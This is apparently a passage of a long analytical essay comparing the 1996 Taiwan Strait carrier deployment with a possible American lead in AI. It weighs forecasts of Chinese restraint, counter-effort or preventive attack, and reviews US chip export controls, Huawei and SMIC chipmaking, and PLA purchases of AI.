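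China might also make a smaller effort than it did after the 1990s. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that whether China "races or holds back" will depend partly on how fast its leaders think AI is advancing and how hard they expect catching up to be. Holding back here means investing less in AI, whereas in 1996 it would have meant firing fewer missiles. China could limit its AI spending without easing military pressure on Taiwan, or the reverse. The same essay notes that even a partial Chinese investment could keep China close behind, or let it catch up unexpectedly.

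Some of the effort does not depend on government orders. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run AI efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his work within about a year. He keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the technology anyway, and he does not want Anthropic in particular to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence of Chinese state policy, but it suggests that talk of permanent American leadership can motivate the people trying to prevent it.

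The case for this forecast is weakest where it predicts Chinese restraint. Bauschard and CNAS give reasons why an AI lead might not bring dominance, but those are also reasons for China not to fear it much. If the lead takes years to become military power, China may have no reason to act more cautiously in the meantime.

### Action before the lead matures

If an American lead would be permanent, China has a reason to act before the United States gets it. The best-known argument of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea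 of mutual assured destruction. As in the nuclear case, the threat is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

To become a forecast that China would actually attack, the argument needs five premises:

1. China's leaders would see the lead coming before it was complete.
2. They would believe that it would be decisive and very hard to reverse.
3. They would think that sabotage or force could stop the American effort or at least delay it.
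4. They would not expect to catch up in time by peaceful means.
5. They would fear American retaliation less than they feared falling behind.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may look much like a company training its next model, so China might strike too early or too late. China also could not be sure that damaging one data centre would stop work at the others. If sabotage would bring only a short delay and a war, threatening it would not be very credible.

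Others have connected the danger with Taiwan. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard himself writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that a belief common in Washington, that the winner of the AI race takes everything, raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

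These warnings do not show that Chinese leaders are considering an attack, and other writers see reasons for both sides to be careful. A RAND paper says that achieving AGI would probably heighten tensions and could help turn competition into conflict. It also argues that both governments would want to avoid a war through miscalculation, and that neither could handle the misuse of AGI alone. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If China cannot tell how close the United States is to AGI, it may assume the worst and act on that.

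China's leaders may also not believe that the AI race has a finishing line. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want to use AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare, research and government, and China's military and security agencies want it for attack and defence. A government with those aims might be much less alarmed by an American lead in the best models, and so less likely either to attack over it or to defer to the United States because of it. But leaders' private views about a decisive military advantage may not be clear from national programmes for using AI in industry, and those views could change quickly after a demonstration of such an advantage.

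Arguments that an AI lead would be decisive also give China a stronger reason to act early. If Chinese leaders believed Brose's claim that nobody can recover from falling behind, and Amodei's that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, waiting would look more dangerous to them than it did in 1996. An American government that advertised its lead to deter China would be giving them evidence that waiting is dangerous.

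### The history that forecasters use

The 1996 crisis hardly figures in these arguments. Thiessen compares AI with nuclear weapons instead, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and Amodei likens selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), draws parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He recalls Henry Kissinger's argument that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because they risked Armageddon. After the Cuban Missile Crisis the superpowers limited their arsenals by treaty, and Ferguson wants a similar détente based on AI arms control.

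The comparison with 1996 therefore rests on similar circumstances, and it holds even if nobody in Beijing has 1996 in mind. In both cases the United States has an advantage that China cannot quickly match and that might matter over Taiwan. Ferguson's cases resemble a close AI race between two armed superpowers. The Taiwan case is more useful if the gap is wide, because it shows how the same Chinese government behaved when it was clearly weaker.

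China could also respond by bargaining, as Ferguson's history shows. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. An agreement would remove China's main reason to act early if each side could check what the other was doing.

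### Where the forecasts part

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose an American lead becomes decisive after *D* years, and China recognizes the danger after *R* years and then needs *C* more years to counter it.

- If *R* + *C* is less than *D*, China counters the lead in time and has little reason to attack.
- If *R* is greater than *D*, China recognizes the danger too late, and the lead may settle the contest.
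- If *R* is less than *D* but *R* + *C* is greater, China sees the lead coming and cannot counter it in time. It then has to choose between accepting defeat and acting early.

Suppose an American lead becomes decisive after five years. If China recognizes it after one year and needs three more to counter it, China is ready in year four. If export controls double that three years to six, China is not ready until year seven. The controls have preserved the American lead, but they have also left China with four years in which it knows that it is losing and can still do something about it. China's decision depends on its leaders' estimates of these times, which may be badly wrong. The lead may also never become decisive, in which case even a slow counter-effort would be enough.

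Three factual questions decide which forecast fits best:

1. How visible is the advantage? A lead can deter China only if Chinese leaders know about it and believe it would work in a war. A lead that stayed hidden until it was complete could win a war without having deterred one. A lead that became visible too soon would give China time to counter it, or a reason to attack.
2. How fast can China counter it? Chan puts Chinese models several months or more behind American ones, Amodei thinks China needs years to make enough advanced chips, and Parrack counts a ninefold difference in computing power. A country could close one of these gaps and remain far behind in another. The forecast of a permanent lead also assumes that China has no cheaper way to blunt American AI than to match it.
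3. Can the United States block the counter-effort? Amodei relies on export controls to delay China, and he thinks a coalition of democracies that dominated powerful AI could contain autocracies. If that worked, the lead might last long enough to settle the contest. If it failed, China would go on building. And if it seemed likely to succeed, China would have its strongest reason to act before it did.

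## How an AI advantage differs from an advantage in carriers

By the second week of March 1996, the carrier *Independence* was off Taiwan with a trained crew and armed aircraft, and newspapers were reporting its location. An AI lead may exist inside a company for months before outsiders learn of it, and may take years to change what a military unit can do. These differences do not all support the same forecast.

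### What China can see

Warships are useful in a crisis partly because foreign leaders can see them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's advice that navies should move their ships to cast a "shadow" over decisions in a rival's capital. Observers could misjudge the strength of the Soviet and American fleets, but nobody doubted that either existed. Soviet warships looked more powerful because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships kept better missiles inside their hulls.

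Some military advantages work only while they stay secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. One of their examples is a reported American effort to use cyberattacks and electronic interference to stop North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them. Such a capability is hard to use for deterrence because a government that hides it deters nobody, one that only claims to have it may not be believed, and one that demonstrates it helps the opponent find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability.

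Green and Long advise governments to hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter. They think a government can more safely reveal one that is not unique, or that the opponent would be slow to counter. AI could produce both kinds. Suppose an American model found a flaw in a Chinese command network. China could repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it, so the United States would keep it secret, but China would not be restrained by an advantage it did not know about. A large force of AI-guided drones would still work after China had seen it. In the 1980s, the United States apparently took a middle course with stealth aircraft, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how.

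A government might also reveal a secret in the middle of a crisis. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists three situations in which this can make sense, including when it substitutes for direct military action. An American president could use an AI demonstration that way during a dispute over Taiwan, much as Clinton used the carriers.

China can already see part of any American lead, because companies release models and publish the models' test scores. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, since much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks countries can make informed estimates of how much computing power a rival has. Finding out who controls it and what it is being used for is harder.

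Even invited experts have trouble measuring an AI advantage. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. Chinese analysts counting data centres in satellite pictures would be far less certain.

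Uncertainty can also make a lead look more threatening than it is. AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human players at the board game Go, was a research project at a company, Google DeepMind. But Chinese military researchers treated such achievements as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). A commercial demonstration could therefore alarm Beijing even if it didn't improve American weapons.

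Because an AI lead is hard to see, China might overlook a real one or attack to stop one that does not exist. This makes the forecast of Chinese restraint less plausible and the other two forecasts more plausible.

### Resolve and reassurance

Chinese leaders already knew in 1996 that American forces were stronger than theirs, but the carriers surprised them by showing that the United States was willing to use those forces. Political scientists call such a move a costly signal, meaning one so expensive or risky that a bluffing government would probably avoid it. Publishing an AI benchmark score puts no American sailors in danger, so China would learn little from it about whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. An AI lead would probably have the carriers' effect only if the United States also deployed ships or troops.

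An AI lead is also harder to withdraw than *Independence*, which could sail home. Two carrier groups could not have overthrown the Chinese government, but Patell and Guest consider an AI advantage so large that a rival would fear for its own survival. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but a rival might attack to prevent it anyway.

The United States could promise not to use its AI that way, but Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making the promise believable. The penalties for breaking it might seem trivial once AI had made the United States far more powerful, and the people who made it might change their minds or leave office. They conclude that a credible promise would be very hard to make if China were certain that the United States alone would get this power. It would be easier if China doubted that a decisive lead was possible or expected to catch up soon, because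 the promise would then have to reassure China only until the situation changed.

The difficulty of reassuring China favours the forecast that it would act early.

### Turning a model into military power

A carrier is ready to use as a weapon when it leaves port, but an AI model has to be connected to sensors, weapons and command systems, and military units have to train with the result. Some of the equipment involved changes very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class nuclear-armed submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The paper warns that if AI greatly sped up science, an adversary might find ways to defeat such systems faster than the United States could modify them. China's submarines and missile silos also take years to modify.

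Secrecy can slow the process further. Holmes notes that a weapon kept completely hidden may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. The United States would have to choose between hiding an AI system from China and letting enough of its own forces learn to use it.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines how AI might affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It finds that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit from AI. It recommends large numbers of weapons, deception, more freedom for junior commanders, and networks that can survive cyberattacks. Several of these would be awkward for a military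 that relies on small numbers of very capable ships and aircraft.

ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes one of the RAND report's examples, in which 950 simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a mathematical model from around the time of the First World War. The best-known model from that period is Frederick Lanchester's square law, which gives a force's strength as

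*S* = *qN*²

where *q* is the quality of each unit and *N* is the number of units. A side with twice as many drones wins unless the other side's drones are more than four times as good. The law assumes that every drone can attack every enemy drone, which may not hold over a wide area. But if it is even roughly right, a better model would often be worth less than a bigger factory, and China already has the advantage in numbers.

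An AI advantage is usually slow to turn into military power, but cyber operations are the main exception. A model that finds flaws in an opponent's software can be useful almost at once, without a shipyard or a new drone unit. The advantage might disappear just as quickly once the opponent repairs the flaws.

If an AI lead turns into military power slowly, China has more time to counter it, though the lead would do little to restrain China at first. The forecast that a lead would settle the contest is most plausible where software alone can do the damage.

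### Two sums about catching up

The speed of AI progress can make a six-month delay look either very large or almost harmless. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. They measure a task by how long it would take a skilled human, and they find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a country is *L* months behind and the doubling time is *d* months, the ratio between the leader's horizon and its own is

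*G* = 2^(*L*/*d*)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. A model six months behind would therefore manage tasks of about eight and a half hours, roughly one working day. With a lag of a year, the gap would be tenfold.

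The threefold figure depends mostly on the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's data. ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent change would move the threefold figure for a six-month gap to between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

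A lead in AI could also grow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. If a leader moved twice as fast as its rival for a year, its lead would grow by 12 months of the rival's progress. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Chinese developers may have sped up too.

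Prices give a very different impression. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If the cost is *P*₀ at the start, then after *t* years it is

*P* = *P*₀ / 13^*t*

A job that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $77,000 a year later and $5,900 after two years. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. Two years later, the quarterly rate of decline is about half as high.

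Falling costs could make up for China's shortage of computing power. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much as China. At a rate of 13-fold a year, costs fall ninefold in a little over ten months. China could then do as much work at today's level as the United States can do now, if the savings came from more efficient models and China's models were just as efficient. By then, the United States could do nine times as much of that work as it can now, or harder work.

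The price trend covers the cost of using AI, but not the cost of training a model that can reach the level. China has to train such a model, steal it or find a developer that gives it away. Some of the price fall also comes from better chips, which American export controls are meant to keep from China. Some of it may be temporary, because, as Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article, investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may understate the real cost.

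The two calculations support different conclusions because the time-horizon calculation compares China with a frontier that keeps advancing, while the price calculation estimates how soon a fixed level of performance becomes affordable. Which one matters depends on the military task.

Once cheap AI models are skilled enough to find a ship in a satellite picture, a much better American model does not take that ability away from China. If they cut two hours from picture processing, the area a carrier could have reached since the picture was taken would shrink from about 60,000 square kilometres to about 2,400. The United States could respond with better decoys, which would raise the level of skill China needed, but China would not have to match the best American model to benefit.

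In a cyber conflict, the defender has to find the flaws that the attacker's newest model can find, so last year's performance may be useless however cheap it is. The same is true of using AI to design better AI. A six-month lead could be decisive in those contests, as it would have to be for the forecast of a settled contest to hold. For jobs like finding ships, the falling price of AI performance helps the side trying to counter the advantage.

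### China's possible counters

Cunningham's tests of speed and credibility, which helped explain why China chose missiles in the 1990s, can also be applied to China's options for responding to an American lead in AI. She does not regard AI itself as a substitute for nuclear threats or conventional victory. In a 2026 interview, she explained that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not meet her criteria for weapons suited to threats of escalation.

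She thinks AI could still change China's approach. If it gave China a significant battlefield advantage over the United States, China might rely on winning a conventional war instead of threatening to escalate. China would have to use AI better than its opponent, so a large American lead would make this less likely and leave China looking for leverage elsewhere.

The table gives rough judgements of how its options would do on the two tests.

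| Option | Speed | Credibility | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Fast | Doubtful | Better American AI may improve American defences |
| Theft of models | Fast | No threat needed | China still needs chips to run them |
| Attacks on data centres | Fast | Low for open attacks | May bring only a delay |
| Anti-satellite attacks | Fast | Moderate | Large groups of small satellites are hard to disable |
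| Cheap drones | Fairly fast | High near Taiwan | Short range |
| Conventional superiority | Slow | High if achieved | A stalemate is not enough |
| Nuclear first use | Fast | Low | The United States can retaliate |

Cyber operations looked more promising in 2000 than they do now. Cunningham says that China has studied the disappointing results of Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine to judge whether such attacks work for coercion. She also told ChinaTalk that a state must disclose something about its capabilities to make its threats credible, which gives China the problem that Green and Long describe. An American AI lead would probably weaken this option more than the others, since models that find flaws for an attacker can also help a defender repair them.

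Stealing a model would reduce the lead directly, and China would not have to threaten anyone. Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would need computing power to adapt and run the model, though falling prices make that easier. If China stole the best model but made no progress of its own, it would be behind by a factor of three again in six months, so it would have to keep stealing or learn enough from each theft to build its own.

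An attack on American data centres would be a much larger step, and a Chinese threat to attack them openly would hardly be credible over a lead that might be temporary. Karl Mueller, also writing for Perry World House, notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay covert. That would lower the risk of retaliation, but China could not gain bargaining power from an attack it denied. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that covert attacks would also be a problem for the United States, which would have to make believable threats to retaliate even when it could not prove who was responsible.

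Scholars disagree about how likely an attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the sceptical end of the debate and the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the other.

Anti-satellite weapons would let China attack the links that connect AI systems to forces far from home. China already has these weapons, so it would not need time to develop them. But Cunningham says the United States has decided to move its national security satellites towards large constellations like SpaceX's Starlink. Destroying a few satellites would then do much less damage than when the United States relied on a few expensive ones.

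Drones have become a better option. Until recently, Cunningham says, armed drones had shorter ranges than missiles, delivered less firepower for the effort and were easier to stop. The war in Ukraine changed her assessment. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used dozens of small, cheap drones to attack Russia's nuclear bombers. Drones are also harder to defend against when they guide themselves in the last part of their flight or attack in swarms. A drone needs only enough AI to find and hit its target, so China could use cheaper models than the American ones. Small drones could not reach Okinawa from the mainland, but Taiwan is much closer.

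In 1995, China would have needed far too long to build conventional forces that could defeat the United States. It has since spent three decades building them, and Cunningham reports that American analysts now worry about a stalemate or worse in a war over Taiwan. She argues that China would still need a way to escalate in a stalemate. A clear ability to win might keep the United States out of the war altogether. An American AI lead could push that ability further out of reach just as China was getting close to it.

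A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan would still be hard to believe, and Cunningham has found little evidence that China is adopting nuclear first use, even as it expands its arsenal. The weapons are more useful for ensuring China's survival. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of the invader's cities. The weaker country could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions.

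If Fearon is wrong, AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that this could give a state unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others. Fearon's argument is stronger for now, because the defender has many cheap options and the attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. That makes it less likely that the contest will be settled or that China will attack in desperation. But it does not help China take Taiwan, because nuclear weapons can protect the mainland from invasion without preventing the United States from sinking a Chinese landing force.

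### Which parts of the 1996 pattern carry over

Of China's responses to the 1995–96 crisis, its effort to counter American forces applies best to an American advantage in AI. China would not need the world's best AI to use self-guiding drones or find ships faster, and it has far more resources than it had in 1996. Most of the weapons it would need already exist in some form, and the falling price of AI would help it improve them.

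An AI lead that was partly secret and not yet built into weapons would give China less reason to hold back than the carriers did. Even the carriers, which everyone could see, may have stopped no more than two missile launches. China might show more restraint if AI made American forces near Taiwan visibly much stronger, but it would then be reacting to ships, aircraft and drones, much as it reacted to the carriers.

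The 14 years China took to end easy American superiority near Taiwan are a poor guide to how long an AI lead would last. A gap in software can close or widen within months, while submarines and satellites take years to build. China could therefore match American models but remain behind in using them, or find a cheap way to counter them while its own models were still inferior.

The crisis offers almost no precedent for attacking a rival to stop its lead, because Chinese leaders in 1996 could order better weapons and expect the military balance to improve. A Chinese government that believed an American AI lead would become permanent would not expect to catch up later.

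## How China has responded so far to American strength in AI

Chinese leaders have not yet faced an American AI lead that looked permanent. Since October 2022, however, the United States has tried to preserve a smaller lead by keeping the best AI chips out of China. This is the nearest thing to a test of the forecasts. Unlike the carriers in March 1996, though, the export controls try to limit what China can build and do not threaten force, so they are a better test of China's efforts to counter American strength than of its restraint.

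### What the United States restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed slightly weaker versions to sell in China, so the department tightened the rule a year later. The revised rule gives each chip a score,

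*T* = *r* × *b*

where *r* is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, scores about 2,400. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a chip is running a finished model, so the score understated how useful it was.

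American policy then changed direction several times. In December 2024 the department extended its controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. By late 2026 the administration was closing loopholes, and a rule further restricting China's access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). These reversals show what China did when American chips became easier to buy.

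### What China was already planning

China's plans for chips and AI came before the US export controls, much as its 1993 military strategy came before the Taiwan crisis. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014. Its "Made in China 2025" programme, launched in 2015, aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials within ten years. In July 2017 the government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

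American pressure also began before 2022. In April 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, and ZTE had to halt its main operations within weeks. In 2019 the United States restricted purchases by Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment and a designer of AI chips. In 2020 it stopped foreign factories that used American tools from making Huawei's chips.

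These earlier shocks were arguably the ones that mattered. In August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose main chip was made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, using a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. The process was several years behind the best in Taiwan but better than many Americans thought SMIC could manage. SMIC's 7-nanometre work began before the controls of October 2022, although commentators took the phone as a response to them. The Canadian firm TechInsights had already found that work in a bitcoin-mining chip that was on sale in 2021.

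China has also been trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never been able to ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a working prototype, though it had not yet produced usable chips. Reuters described the effort as about six years old, which would mean it began around the time of the measures against Huawei.

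### Money, chips and pressure on buyers

The national chip fund is the easiest part of the counter-effort to measure.

| Fund | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase on the previous fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | Nearly half |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | Nearly 70 percent |

China's third chip fund, worth about $47 billion, was the first it set up after the export controls of October 2022, but the whole fund may not have been a response to them. China had been setting up a fund every five years, so one was due in 2024 anyway. If the funds had kept growing at the same rate, the third would have had about 300 billion yuan, which is about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) less than it actually had. Only that difference would then be attributable to the controls. This estimate is crude, because the trend rests on two earlier funds and the second may itself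 have been a response to American pressure on ZTE and Huawei. It also leaves out support from local governments, tax breaks and state banks, which make up much of China's aid to chipmakers.

China's output of AI chips is hard to estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Kessler had a reason to give a low number, since it suggested that the controls were working, and Huawei may not make as many chips as it planned.

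Huawei also used intermediaries to get chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite the American rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei got more than two million. Each 910C contains two, so that would be enough for about a million 910Cs before any losses in assembly. China's growing supply of "domestic" AI chips in 2024 and 2025 therefore came partly from evading those rules.

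China's pressure on companies not to buy American chips is better evidence of a deliberate choice. After the United States allowed Nvidia's H20 chip back into China in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September the regulator reportedly told large firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that those in the early stages of construction had to remove foreign ones. When the H200 became available, Chinese officials first held up imports and then approved some of them.

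China was willing to give up some computing power to create customers for its own chipmakers, rather than buy every American chip it could get to catch up in AI as fast as possible. The export controls may explain this, since they had shown that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. The Financial Times reported that China was also reacting to a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that some Chinese leaders found insulting. He had said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

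The Five-Year Plan for 2021–25, which the legislature approved in March 2021, made technological self-reliance a national priority and listed AI among the technologies China most wanted to master. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–30 plan keep the same goal but use more urgent language on chips, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. They also call for AI to spread throughout the economy and for the PLA to keep bringing it into its forces. A separate government plan from August 2025 sets a target of 90 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030.

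### Whether the controls spurred China or slowed it

The main argument that the controls spurred China is that they increased demand for Chinese chips. Huawei had been selling AI chips since 2019, but Chinese companies mostly preferred Nvidia's, which were faster and came with software that their engineers already knew. Once Nvidia's best chips were off the market, they had to help make Chinese ones work. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that had lost money for years, reported a profit for the first half of 2025 on revenue of 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

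For years before 2022, Beijing wanted Chinese chips but did not manage to make China's own technology companies buy them. The timing is much stronger evidence that the export controls led these companies to buy Chinese chips than that the controls led to the investment funds.

The argument that the controls slowed China is based on its AI developers, who say they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, partly because the Americans had so much more computing power. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips at the government's urging. It ran into repeated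 technical failures and went back to Nvidia chips for the training, and the model was late.

These statements are persuasive because the people making them had little to gain from admitting weakness to investors and customers, though they might have wanted more state support or looser American rules. Restricted chips also reached China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If DeepSeek and Alibaba were short of chips even with this smuggling, tighter controls would have hurt them more.

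Both cases can be right, because the controls quickly reduced the computing power available to China's AI developers and also increased orders for China's chipmakers. The extra orders will matter more if Chinese factories learn to make good chips in large numbers, which they still have to do without the best chipmaking machines.

China might have built a strong chip industry without any American pressure. It built strong electric car and battery industries without facing a comparable American embargo, mainly through subsidies, a huge home market and fierce competition. Chipmaking is much harder, partly because a new factory cannot easily win customers from a better foreign one. American export controls removed that obstacle. They probably sped up an effort whose direction China had set between 2014 and 2019 and brought it more customers, but they added rather less money than the headline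 figures suggest.

### How close China is now

Chinese AI models are much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models on a combined index of benchmarks and found in January 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months. That agrees with Kyle Chan's estimate. At the doubling rate METR found, a seven-month lag means the American model can handle tasks nearly four times as long as the Chinese model can.

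Chips can be compared directly. Huawei sells a system called CloudMatrix 384 that links 384 of its 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it could do about 300 quadrillion operations a second, against 180 quadrillion for an Nvidia system with 72 chips. Huawei's system is therefore about 1.7 times as powerful, but it gets there with more than five times as many chips, so each one does a little under a third as much work:

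(300 ÷ 384) ÷ (180 ÷ 72) ≈ 0.31

It also uses about four times as much electricity, or more than twice as much for the same amount of computation. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this. The number of chips is a more serious constraint, because Chinese factories produce few good ones.

By this measure the gap has been widening. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. He estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be about 17 times as powerful in 2027. He also estimated that the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 had about 5 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia made, and that this share would fall to 2 percent by 2027. McGuire supports the controls, and the companies' plans could change, but he used Huawei's own product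 roadmap.

Chinese models can be only seven months behind American ones despite the large gap in hardware. Chinese developers still have Nvidia chips, which they have bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. They can study what American companies publish and train their models on the answers of American models. They have also learned to use computing power efficiently. These methods help more with catching up than with taking the lead, and more with building one good model than with running millions of copies. A large American advantage in chips could therefore exist for years without showing up in benchmark scores.

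### What the PLA has been buying

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. In mechanized warfare, armies fight with engines and firepower. In "informatized" warfare, sensors and networks connect their forces. In "intelligentized" warfare, AI helps find targets, plan operations, run unmanned weapons and make decisions faster than the enemy can. Xi told the party congress in October 2017 to speed up military AI development, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon. The PLA therefore had the goal of intelligentized warfare at least three years before the chip controls.

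The best public evidence of what AI the PLA has bought comes from a 2021 study by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched more than 66,000 PLA purchasing records from April to November 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The PLA was buying AI for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics, training, electronic warfare and targeting, among other things. The researchers estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified were on American sanctions or export control lists.

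In a second study, in 2022, Fedasiuk and other colleagues looked at 24 contracts that mentioned AI chips. Nearly all of the 97 chips they could identify were designed by American companies, and they found no orders for advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. So just before the controls, the PLA's AI depended on chips designed in the country it was preparing to fight, which gives China a good military reason to want its own chips whatever they cost.

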